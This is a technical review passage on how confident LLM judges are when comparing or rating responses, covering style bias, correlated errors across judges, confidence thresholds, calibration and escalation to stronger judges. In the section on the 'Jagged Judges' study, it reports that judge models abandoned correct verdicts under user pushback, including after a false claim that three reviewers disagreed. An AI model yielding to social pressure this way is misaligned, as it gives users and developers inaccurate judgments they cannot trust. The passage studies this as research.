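On JudgeBench, the judges rank differently in the last two columns. A larger share of GPT-6's errors are confident than of JEV's, but GPT-6's confident verdicts are less likely to be wrong. GPT-6 made about 24 errors on the 350 pairs and was confident on roughly 300 of them, while JEV made 75 errors and was confident on 138. The share of errors that are confident is useful for setting a threshold to catch most of a judge's mistakes, while the error rate among confident verdicts is useful for deciding whether to trust one of them.

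Gemini 3.1 Pro made a larger share of its errors with high confidence than either of them did. Its confidence was at least 0.9 on 53% of its RewardBench errors and 68% of its JudgeBench errors.

### When the wrong answer has the better style

Li and colleagues tested the effect of style using 500 prompts from RM-Bench. Each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer, and each answer comes in three versions: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. By pairing different versions, they can give the style advantage to either answer.

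| Style of the rejected answer | JEV accuracy | GPT-6 accuracy | JEV error rate at 0.9 or above | GPT-6 error rate at 0.9 or above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plainer than the preferred answer | 89.4% | 90.3% | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| Same | 85.4% | 91.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| More elaborate | 76.6% | 90.1% | 10.0% | 4.9% |

Style barely affects GPT-6's accuracy, but it strongly affects JEV. A confident JEV verdict is more than five times as likely to be wrong when the incorrect answer is the more elaborate one as when it is the plainer one. JEV's confidence also becomes less useful for telling right verdicts from wrong ones. With both answer orders averaged, its AUROC was 0.84 when the styles matched and 0.76 when the incorrect answer was more elaborate.

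Averaging did not remove the confident errors. Among pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate, JEV's averaged confidence was at least 0.9 on 720, and 57 of those verdicts were wrong. An averaged confidence above 0.75 is possible only if JEV chose the same answer in both orders, so it chose the wrong answer both times on all 57. Most of these errors had confidence below 0.99, and only 5 of the 354 verdicts at or above that level were wrong.

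The top row of the table suggests that testing a judge on ordinary data can be misleading. If the better answers in a benchmark also tend to be more polished, a bias towards polish makes the judge more accurate and its confidence seem justified. The same judge could do much worse on answers from a model that writes well but reasons badly.

Judges can also be confident when they have no good way to tell what is right. Li and colleagues asked three judges whether 200 chatbot responses contained invented content, without giving them a source to check against. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels on 54% to 56% of responses, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. JEV's AUROC was 0.498, so no threshold would have helped. On 400 summaries that came with the source document, the three judges agreed with about 69% of the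 labels. The texts and labels also differed, so the missing source may not explain the whole gap. These verdicts were on single responses, and pairwise comparison might be easier because the judge could notice where two responses contradict each other.

### Does a second judge expose these errors?

Asking another judge works well if the two make mistakes on different pairs. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 overlap on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of pairs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.56, where 0 means they err independently and 1 means they err on exactly the same pairs.

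For two judges with the same error rate e and an error correlation ρ,

P(both wrong) = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

With e = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, both judges are wrong on 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. With only two possible verdicts, judges that are both wrong also agree with each other. The same arithmetic gives the chance that a second judge objects when the first is wrong, and how often it objects for no good reason:

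| Second judge | Objects to a wrong verdict | Objects to a right verdict | Objections that are justified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 92% | 8% | 50% |
| Another frontier judge, correlation 0.56 | 40% | 4% | 50% |
| Small open-weight judge, 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 55% | 33% | 13% |

A second frontier judge would miss about 60% of the first one's errors. The small open-weight judge catches more of them, because its errors are nearly unrelated to those of the frontier judges, but seven out of eight of its objections are false alarms. (Its accuracy and correlation are averages from the same study.)

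Voting doesn't get around the problem. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the three frontier judges averaged 71% accuracy and their majority vote reached only 68%. Hossain and colleagues express the overlap as an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide as much information as 1.4 independent judges, though this figure doesn't predict how accurate their majority vote is. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar overlap in a larger panel, whose nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On about half of those items, the judges wrongly chose the label "contradiction", as one would expect if they shared a bias.

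Part of the correlation between judges' errors probably comes from wrong labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that got the pair right is marked wrong. Suppose two judges each have a true error rate of 5%, their errors are independent, and 3% of the labels are wrong. Their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random hardly changed the correlation for their ten open-weight judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of pairs, so label errors could affect their correlation less than they can for frontier judges.

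A human check by Li and colleagues suggests that some apparent judge errors are actually label errors. JEV and GPT-6 both disagreed with the label on 29 of the 750 RewardBench and JudgeBench pairs in the check. The reviewers confirmed the label on 8 of the 29, sided with the judges on 6, and found no clear winner on the other 15. So when several good judges confidently reject a label, someone should check the label before counting their verdicts as errors.

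### Confident errors are the ones other judges repeat

The correlations above cover errors at every level of confidence. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, examined only the confident ones. Their judges rated single texts against written criteria, such as how interesting a chatbot's reply is, instead of comparing two responses. The study took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets, 84 in total, and checked how GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had rated the same items.

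The three LLM judges repeated JEV's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts (96%). Rao and Callison-Burch estimated that about 50% would have matched by coincidence, based on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. They did the same analysis for Perplexity's Decider and found that 86.5% of the verdicts repeated its confident errors, compared with about 48% expected by coincidence.

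Taking the median of the three judges' ratings barely helped. The median gave the same wrong answer on 82 of JEV's 84 confident errors and on 73 of the Decider's 84. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated JEV's answer about 95% of the time.

The LLM judges repeated 58% to 68% of all JEV's errors, depending on the dataset, but 81% to 93% of the errors in JEV's top confidence band. A second opinion is therefore least likely to help when the first judge is most confident. This may be because a clear but misleading cue in the text makes one judge confident and leads the others to the same wrong verdict.

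Running one judge several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled repeated verdicts from the same judge on LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges. The correlation between errors on different runs was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. By the formula above, five runs of a Qwen3 judge are equivalent to about one independent vote. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B rose only from 46.3% with one run to 48.2% with five. It mostly repeats its errors across runs, so sampling confidence would be high on many of them. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

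### Average confidence across a panel

Averaging several judges' confidences can hide disagreement between them. Suppose two judges give "28" a probability of 0.95 and two others give it 0.05. Each judge is 95% confident in its own verdict, so the panel's average confidence is 0.95, even though the panel is evenly split. Averaging the probabilities of "28" instead gives 0.50, which shows the disagreement.

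Ba and colleagues compared the two calculations on five benchmarks, along with their own risk score, SCUR. SCUR predicts each judge's probability from those of the other judges. It assigns a higher risk when the panel's predicted preference is weak, when a judge departs from its prediction, and when changes such as an order swap should move the panel's probabilities a lot. The table gives the AUROC for separating right majority verdicts from wrong ones:

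| Benchmark | Average of the judges' confidences | Confidence of the average probability | SCUR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.647 | 0.674 | 0.696 |
| HaluEval | 0.718 | 0.728 | 0.732 |
| MMLU | 0.693 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| LLMBar | 0.498 | 0.623 | 0.654 |
| LLMEval² | 0.603 | 0.553 | 0.632 |

Averaging the probabilities first did better on four of the five benchmarks. The exception, LLMEval², had only 40 test items, so its result is very uncertain.

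Neither kind of average can help much when the whole panel confidently agrees on the wrong answer. Ba and colleagues also tested what each score adds beyond the votes by comparing right and wrong verdicts with the same pattern of votes. For example, they compared a 4-to-1 verdict only with other 4-to-1 verdicts in which the same four judges agreed. In these comparisons, the average AUROC was 0.62 for the average confidence, 0.61 for the average probability and 0.69 for SCUR. In one Chatbot Arena example, all the judges disagreed with the human vote, but SCUR still ranked the verdict as very risky because of its estimated sensitivity to swapping the order of the answers. SCUR needs no human labels, but it can't detect a bias that affects every judge equally and doesn't change with the order of the answers or the wording of the prompt.

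### When people disagree with each other

A confident verdict can also differ from the human label because people disagree about which response is better. Suppose 60% of readers prefer one response, and a judge picks it with a confidence of 0.95. The judge agrees with the majority, but its confidence is 35 percentage points too high as a forecast of a random reader's vote. Its expected Brier score against such votes is 0.36, compared with 0.24 for a judge that picks the same response with a confidence of 0.60.

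A small panel of annotators is only slightly more reliable than a single annotator. If each annotator has a 60% chance of picking the more popular response, the majority of three picks it 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). A researcher would need about 65 annotators per pair for the majority label to match the more popular response 95% of the time.

A 60/40 split in readers' labels can mean that 60% prefer one response and 40% the other. It could also mean that 20% prefer the first, nobody prefers the second, and the remaining 80% see no difference but pick one at random because they have to choose. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that labels without a tie option can't distinguish such cases. A judge's confidence of 0.95 seems more reasonable in the second case, because everyone with a preference has the same one, although most readers would call the pair a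 tie.

The evidence on whether judges become less confident when people disagree is mostly indirect. On the six datasets where Rao and Callison-Burch had several human ratings per item, 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors were on items that split the raters, so JEV can be very confident about contested items. This doesn't show that its confidence is unrelated to disagreement, because raters may split on most items in those datasets, and a judge is more likely to get a label wrong when people disagree about it. Disagreement also can't explain every confident error. In a separate sample from HealthBench, which contains chatbot replies to health questions, the doctors who labelled the items were unanimous on 11 of JEV's 12 confident errors.

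Zhang and colleagues report more encouraging results for a statistical model that combines human labels with an LLM judge's verdicts on both orderings of each pair. The model's uncertainty was higher where people disagreed more. But because the model uses human labels and the judge supplied only verdicts, the result is only weak evidence about the judge's own confidence. A developer who expects contested pairs could sample some, collect several human votes on each, and check whether the judge's confidence falls as the vote gets closer.

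### What happens when someone challenges the verdict

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested how firmly nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, held their verdicts. The judges classified single items, for example as safe or unsafe, or as written by a person or an AI. A scripted user then disputed the verdict for up to ten turns. In another version, a second LLM wrote new arguments as the conversation went on.

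On items chosen to be borderline, the judges changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts under scripted pushback and 62% to 91% when an LLM argued with them. The most effective opening line was a false claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed, which changed about 27% of verdicts in one turn. On an ordinary sample from one of the datasets, the rate under scripted pushback was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the arguing LLM still changed about 70% of verdicts.

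A model's stability without pressure poorly predicted its stability under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 2% of its verdicts when the researchers repeated the prompt, added random characters or reordered the arguments, the lowest rate of the nine models, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. After a single challenge, GPT-5 changed its verdict on 32% of items and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 7%.

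On the datasets with known answers, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pushback went from right to wrong, as did 70% of those caused by the arguing LLM. Challenging judges therefore usually made them less accurate. A changed verdict could still be a useful warning sign. Suppose a judge is right on 70 of 100 items with two possible labels, and a challenge changes 25 verdicts, 15 of them from right to wrong. Its accuracy falls to 65%, but the challenge changed only 21% of the right verdicts (15 of 70) and 33% of the wrong ones (10 of 30). When a challenge changes a verdict, a developer could keep the original and send the item for review.

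*Jagged Judges* compared several predictors of whether a verdict would change when challenged, and the best was how strongly the nine judges agreed beforehand. Stronger agreement went with fewer changes, with an average correlation of 0.59 in absolute value. The correlation was 0.42 for a single judge's consistency across repeated runs and 0.37 for its consistency after reordering. The paper doesn't test whether token or stated confidence predicts which verdicts will change. Most judges never face a challenge, because developers call them once and record the answer. A correct verdict is at greater risk in systems where the person or model being judged can appeal, since a persuasive appeal may overturn it.

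## Can a confidence threshold make verdicts dependable?

A threshold can hold the error rate among accepted verdicts near a chosen limit, but only if the developer sets it using labelled pairs from the same kind of task. Treating the judge's confidence as its actual accuracy doesn't work. When Jung and colleagues kept only GPT-4 verdicts with confidence above 0.9, those verdicts reached 90% agreement with people in only 42% of runs. Their own method, which accounts for sampling error in the labelled pairs, met its targets in about 90% of runs but set aside 37% to 57% of the pairs.

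### Rescaling the number

The simplest use of labelled verdicts is to correct the confidence itself. Temperature scaling divides the judge's log-odds by a number T, which the developer chooses so that the new probabilities fit the labels as well as possible:

new log-odds = old log-odds / T

T has the same effect here as the temperature in the softmax. Isotonic regression assumes less about the shape of the correction. It fits the non-decreasing step function that best matches the observed accuracy, so it might change every confidence between 0.90 and 0.97 to 0.72 and every higher confidence to 0.85.

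With two labels, temperature scaling is a strictly increasing function of confidence, so it keeps verdicts in the same order and leaves AUROC unchanged, though it can bring ECE almost to zero. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because its flat steps give some verdicts the same confidence. If the judge can also call a tie, temperature scaling can reorder verdicts. For example, a verdict with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has higher confidence than one with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, but at T = 0.5 their confidences become 0.51 and 0.63.

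Landesberg saw the same limit when using judges' scores to pick the best of four responses. Isotonic regression raised the correlation between the scores and the reference labels by about 23% on average across five judges. But the judges' picks got no better, capturing 0.3 percentage points less of the possible improvement over random choice.

A correction fitted on one kind of data may also be wrong for another. Li and colleagues fitted a temperature for JEV on a small labelled sample from each of three benchmarks and got 0.65 for RewardBench, 2.15 for JudgeBench and 4.45 for HaluEval, a factuality benchmark. With two labels, those temperatures change a confidence of 0.90 to 0.97, 0.74 and 0.62 respectively. On new items from the same benchmarks, the correction improved the fit for HaluEval and worsened it for the other two. The samples had only 32 pairs for JudgeBench and 64 for RewardBench,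 which is probably too few to fit even one parameter.

### Two thresholds that fail

A developer who wants 90% agreement might accept every verdict with confidence of at least 0.9. This would work if the judge were calibrated. The developer could also label a few hundred pairs and take the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate is under 10%. Jung and colleagues tried both approaches with GPT-4-turbo and compared them with their own method, which uses three judges. They repeated each test 1,000 times with random splits of the data. The table gives the share of runs that met the target, with coverage in brackets.

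| Test set and target | Raw confidence | Observed error rate | Jung and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TL;DR, 90% agreement | 42.0% (89.6%) | 47.5% (57.7%) | 90.8% (55.7%) |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% agreement | 0.1% (95.2%) | 54.4% (60.9%) | 91.0% (63.2%) |
| Auto-J, 80% agreement | 2.4% (72.0%) | 56.5% (42.9%) | 90.2% (42.6%) |

Even the 42% looks too high. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on TL;DR was at most 78.8%. If it kept 89.6% of its verdicts and every verdict it dropped was wrong, those it kept would still be only 88% accurate.

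The second method fails about half the time because an observed error rate is about as likely to be too low as too high. Searching for the lowest threshold makes failure more likely, since the search favours thresholds where the labelled sample happened to contain few errors.

### Simulated Annotators and the binomial bound

The method that Jung and colleagues propose takes its confidence from Simulated Annotators. In their version, each prompt holds example judgments from one human annotator, and the judge predicts what that annotator would choose. The confidence is the larger of the two average probabilities, rather than a share of runs:

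confidence = the larger, over the two responses, of (1/N) Σⱼ p(response | the pair, annotator j's examples)

If five such prompts give "28" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, the judge picks "28" with a confidence of 0.75.

For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, simulating five annotators with five examples each cut ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. Much of this gain didn't depend on real human choices, since ECE was still 0.113 and AUROC 0.705 when Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' choices with random ones. On TL;DR, random choices also gave most of the improvement in ECE, but almost none of the improvement in AUROC. Averaging over several prompts therefore seems to reduce overconfidence by itself, while real human choices sometimes help identify errors.

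The next step is to test whether a threshold is safe. Suppose that n labelled verdicts have confidence above the threshold and k of them are wrong. Jung and colleagues compute the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with so few errors:

upper bound = the largest R for which P(k or fewer errors in n verdicts, if the true rate is R) ≥ δ

Here δ, set to 0.1, is the failure probability the user will tolerate. The threshold passes if the upper bound is no higher than the target error rate.

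A developer usually wants to test many thresholds, and a bad one might pass by luck. Jung and colleagues handle this with fixed-sequence testing. They start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, lower it step by step until a threshold fails, and use the last one that passed. The search can end on a bad threshold only if the strictest bad threshold in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. Testing thresholds in any order and keeping the most permissive one that passes would give bad thresholds many more chances to pass by luck.

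This argument holds even if accuracy doesn't rise steadily with confidence, but a dip in accuracy may stop the search early, so that it accepts fewer verdicts than it could have. Starting with too strict a threshold has the same effect. With a 10% error target and δ = 0.1, a threshold needs at least 22 verdicts above it to pass, even if all of them are correct, because 0.9²¹ is still above 0.1. A developer should therefore choose a starting threshold with enough verdicts above it, and do so before looking at the labels.

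The full method chains three judges. Mistral-7B judges every pair first, GPT-3.5 judges the pairs on which Mistral-7B's confidence falls below its threshold, and GPT-4-turbo judges the pairs still undecided. Each judge has its own threshold, tested on the pairs that earlier judges left undecided, and is allotted a third of the total failure probability. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-turbo supplied only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts.

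The chain doesn't always save money. With five simulated annotators, it cost 2.8 times as much in API fees as having GPT-4 judge every pair once. With one annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%, so most users would presumably prefer that version.

People also disagreed more about the pairs that the chain left unjudged. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human votes on each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, the more popular response received 90.2% of the votes on pairs the chain judged and 81.5% on pairs it did not. The two groups hardly differed in how similar the paired responses were in length or wording.

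### SCOPE's rule

Badshah and colleagues use a simpler test in SCOPE. Their confidence is the two-order average, and a threshold qualifies if the labelled verdicts it accepts satisfy

errors − α × (accepted verdicts) ≤ −1

where α is the target error rate. At α = 0.1, each right verdict earns a credit of 0.1, each wrong one costs 0.9, and the total credit must be at least 1. SCOPE then takes the most permissive threshold that qualifies, even if a stricter one doesn't.

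Suppose a candidate threshold accepts 100 labelled verdicts and the target error rate is 10%. SCOPE's rule allows nine errors, because 9 − 10 = −1. The binomial bound with δ = 0.1 allows only five. If the true error rate were 10%, a sample of 100 would have five or fewer errors 5.8% of the time and six or fewer 11.7% of the time. Because 11.7% is above δ, six errors are too many to rule out a 10% error rate. The upper bound is about 9.1% for five errors and 10.3% for six.

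| Accepted labelled verdicts | Most errors under SCOPE's rule | Most errors under the binomial bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 87 |

The bound becomes less demanding as labels accumulate, since a larger sample leaves less room for luck.

With a 10% error target, SCOPE's error rates, averaged over 1,000 random splits, stayed between 9.7% and 9.9% for all twelve combinations of judge and benchmark. Coverage, the share of verdicts kept, varied much more, from 25% for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench to 98% for Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench. On MT-Bench, lowering the target from 10% to 5% reduced Llama-3.1-70B's coverage from 54% to 7%.

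Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE raises coverage for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench to 25%, from 10% with a naive threshold. But the naive threshold used token confidence from a single ordering of the two responses, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from SCOPE's rule.

### A guarantee on average and a guarantee with high probability

The two rules differ in strictness because they offer different guarantees. SCOPE is designed to keep the error rate at or below 10% on average over all the labelled samples a developer might have drawn. Suppose half of those samples lead to a threshold with a true error rate of 8% and half to one with 12%, and both thresholds accept the same number of verdicts. The average is 10%, which meets the guarantee, even though half of the developers would get an error rate above 10%.

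Jung and colleagues promise that at least 90% of possible labelled samples will lead to a threshold with a true error rate of 10% or less. That suits a developer who sets one threshold and relies on it for months. A company that runs hundreds of separate evaluations, each with its own labelled sample, might be satisfied with a limit on the average error rate across them.

However, SCOPE's proof has a gap. One step treats the new pair as interchangeable with the labelled pairs, but the rule chose the threshold using only the labelled pairs. If a judge is wrong 12% of the time at every level of confidence, any set of its verdicts will have a true error rate of 12%, so the only way to respect a 10% limit is to accept nothing. But SCOPE's rule accepts verdicts whenever some threshold looks good enough in the sample, and it is enough for the ten most confident verdicts to be right, which happens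 in 28% of samples (0.88¹⁰). The average error rate among accepted verdicts is then 12%, above the promised limit. SCOPE worked in the experiments because its confidence ranked errors fairly well and each labelled sample had 1,000 pairs. The same judge would pass the binomial bound in at most 10% of samples.

### New pairs must resemble the labelled ones

Both methods assume that the labelled pairs are effectively a random sample from the same pool as the new pairs. A new style of response, a change to the judge's prompt or a harder set of questions can break this assumption.

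Jung and colleagues tested one realistic change by using different chatbots' responses for the labelled and new pairs. Their method still met targets of 75% to 90% agreement in at least 90% of runs, although coverage at the 85% target fell from 63% to 55%. This is reassuring for judging a new chatbot on familiar kinds of questions, but it is little evidence that the method would work on new kinds.

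The promised error rate is also an average over all accepted verdicts. It can be 10% overall but 4% on easy chat questions and 30% on mathematics. Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they chose a threshold for passing JEV's doubtful pairs to GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 96 labelled pairs, two thirds of them from RewardBench, and allowed a loss of up to two points relative to GPT-5.6. The resulting threshold of 0.7 led to a gain of 0.8 points on new RewardBench pairs and a loss of 4.8 on JudgeBench. Because most of the new pairs also came from RewardBench, the overall loss was only about 0.1 points.

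### Passing doubtful pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can escalate low-confidence pairs to another model instead of leaving them unjudged. Li and colleagues had JEV judge each pair in both orders and accepted its verdict if the averaged confidence was at least 0.9. GPT-6 Astra judged the rest without seeing JEV's verdict. They fixed the rule in advance, using 96 labelled pairs to set the threshold. They then tested the combination on 1,610 other pairs from the same two benchmarks, and later on two new collections.

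| Pairs | JEV alone | JEV, then GPT-6 | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| Both benchmarks (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| PPE, new (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| JudgeBench with Claude's responses, new (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
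| Both new collections (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

On the first 1,610 pairs, the combination of JEV and GPT-6 was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. The combination can beat GPT-6 because JEV is sometimes confident and right on pairs that GPT-6 gets wrong. The pairs escalated to GPT-6 contained 85% of JEV's errors.

The new collections were a harder test because JEV was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6 on them. PPE pairs a right and a wrong answer to questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. Li and colleagues used 100 labelled pairs from each collection to set its threshold, which was 0.95 for PPE and 0.99 for JudgeBench. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but escalated 74% of the pairs, so it saved only a quarter of the fee. The procedure should escalate often when the first judge is weak, since the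 alternative is to accept that judge's errors.

Escalation also saves time when few pairs need it. In a live run on 510 of the earlier pairs, the median wait was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for GPT-6 alone. On the new collections, the medians were 1.87 and 1.91 seconds.

Other cheap first judges did worse with the same rule and the same labelled pairs. With GPT-4.1 mini as the first judge, the combination's accuracy stayed within a point of GPT-6's, but GPT-4.1 mini's confidence was so uninformative that the combination cost 62% of GPT-6's fee on RewardBench and 98% on JudgeBench. With GPT-OSS 120B, the combination was cheap but lost 7.4 points of accuracy on JudgeBench.

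### What 100 labels can buy

The choice of rule mattered more than the number of labels. For each labelled pair, Li and colleagues record a difference d, which is 1 if the combination is right and GPT-6 alone is wrong, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The simple rule takes the most permissive threshold whose average d is at least −0.02, a loss of two points. The cautious rule requires

average d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

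where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of labelled pairs. The left side is an approximate lower bound on the true difference, with 95% confidence.

On the labelled PPE pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points and would have passed the simple rule. The lower bound on the change was −4.3 points, so the threshold had to be raised to 0.95 under the cautious rule, and at that level no points were lost.

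Li and colleagues simulated both rules 2,000 times. Each time, they set thresholds using a labelled sample from their 1,850 RewardBench and JudgeBench pairs, then scored those thresholds on the remaining pairs. The simple rule lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of draws, regardless of the number of labels. The cautious rule lost that much in about 5% of draws with 96 labels. Using separate thresholds for the two benchmarks lowered this to 0.6%, and doubling the labels to 192 lowered it to 0.1%. The typical cost was about a third of GPT-6's fee. Li and colleagues note that these figures are optimistic for a new task because every sample came from the same pool.

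The cautious rule can understate the risk of a loss when the sample is small. If the combination and GPT-6 alone are right on exactly the same labelled pairs, s is zero and so is the lower bound, which wrongly implies that a loss has been ruled out. 100 such pairs are still compatible with a true loss of up to about 3 points at the same 95% confidence. A developer who can't accept a loss of that size needs more labels.

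This kind of rule also guarantees less than the previous two, because it keeps the combination close to GPT-6, including GPT-6's mistakes, and puts no limit on the error rate. Rao and Callison-Burch found that this matters a lot when judges rate texts against written criteria, because LLM judges repeat most of JEV's confident errors. In their tests, escalation mainly saved money. Even with thresholds chosen after seeing the answers, a chain that started with JEV beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, and by at most 1.7 points when the second judge was a more expensive model.

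Confident errors limit the pairwise results too. On RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer is more elaborate, the combination scored a point below GPT-6 at a threshold of 0.9. Raising the threshold to 0.99 closed the gap but meant escalating 76% of the pairs.

### Training a better confidence

A better confidence measure lets a developer accept more verdicts at the same error rate. Jin and colleagues tried to learn one, partly because they found that confidence from Simulated Annotators can fail to rise with human agreement. With Llama-3-8B as the judge on Chatbot Arena, raising the confidence threshold did not reliably raise the share of accepted verdicts that matched the human choice.

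Their method gives the judge many different sets of example judgments and records the probability it assigns to the first response each time. A small neural network turns these probabilities into a confidence. Training uses pairs of verdicts, one right and one wrong, and penalizes the network unless it scores the right one higher by some margin. The margin adjusts during training. A large margin separates right and wrong verdicts more clearly, but it may be impossible to achieve when the labels are noisy.

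The learned confidence had an AUROC 0.03 to 0.10 higher than Simulated Annotators for five judges on four datasets. Jin and colleagues then put both into the three-judge method of Jung and colleagues, with a target of 85% agreement and a promised success rate of 90%. One chain started with Llama-3-8B and the other with Mistral-7B. These are the shares of runs that met the target:

| Dataset | Llama chain, Simulated Annotators | Llama chain, learned | Mistral chain, Simulated Annotators | Mistral chain, learned |
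| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% | 72.8% | 82.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% | 59.0% | 64.3% |

The learned confidence did better in every row, but it reached the guaranteed 90% in only two of the eight cases. Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to confidence that doesn't rise steadily with agreement. That can't be the whole explanation, because fixed-sequence testing should then lose coverage, not violate the guarantee. The labelled and test pairs were random splits of the same data, so a mismatch between them is unlikely. Chance variation in the test sets could explain a few misses, but not a success rate of 43%. The researchers probably ran the tests in a way that doesn't meet all of the theorem's requirements.

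The learned confidence also requires a lot of data and computation. It needs about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset. As defined, the method uses every possible subset of each annotator's examples, which means 155 prompts per pair with five annotators and five examples each (5 × 31).

The linear probes that Radharapu and colleagues trained take much less compute to run, because they use activations that the judging run already produces. A developer can apply the binomial test to any learned confidence, provided that the labelled pairs used for the test were not also used in training. Otherwise the confidence will look better on those pairs than on new ones.

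### Where another human label helps most

Landesberg's results suggest that sending the least confident verdicts to a person can be a poor use of human labels when some mistakes are worse than others. The value of a label depends on how likely the judge is to be wrong and how much worse the wrong choice would be.

Suppose a developer publishes whichever response the judge picks, and quality is scored from 0 to 1. On one pair, the judge is 55% sure and the responses differ in quality by 0.01. Getting a human label would raise the quality of the published response by 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.0045 on average. On another pair, the judge is 90% sure and the responses differ by 0.40. A label there would raise quality by 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04 on average, about nine times as much, even though the judge's confidence is much higher.

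Judges are often unsure because the two responses are nearly equal in quality. In Landesberg's pairwise test, GPT-5 was right on 66% of pairs with a small difference in quality and 94% of pairs with a large one. Many of its mistakes therefore meant choosing a response that was only slightly worse than the other.

Landesberg looked for the questions where a label would most improve the choice among four responses. A small gap between the judge's top scores was a weak guide. The width of the judge's stated interval, or the disagreement between repeated scores, worked better but captured only 26% of the benefit of an ideal allocation. Landesberg considers choosing questions at random a strong baseline for low-stakes uses. These results come from scoring responses one by one, so pairwise confidence might be a better guide. If every wrong verdict counts the same, as in an accuracy score, well-calibrated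 confidence does show where labels will fix the most errors.

If people label only the pairs below the confidence threshold, nobody measures the error rate above it, and a threshold that worked last month could fail without anyone noticing. A developer should therefore also have people label a random sample of the verdicts above the threshold, and repeat this whenever the judge, the prompt or the kind of question changes.
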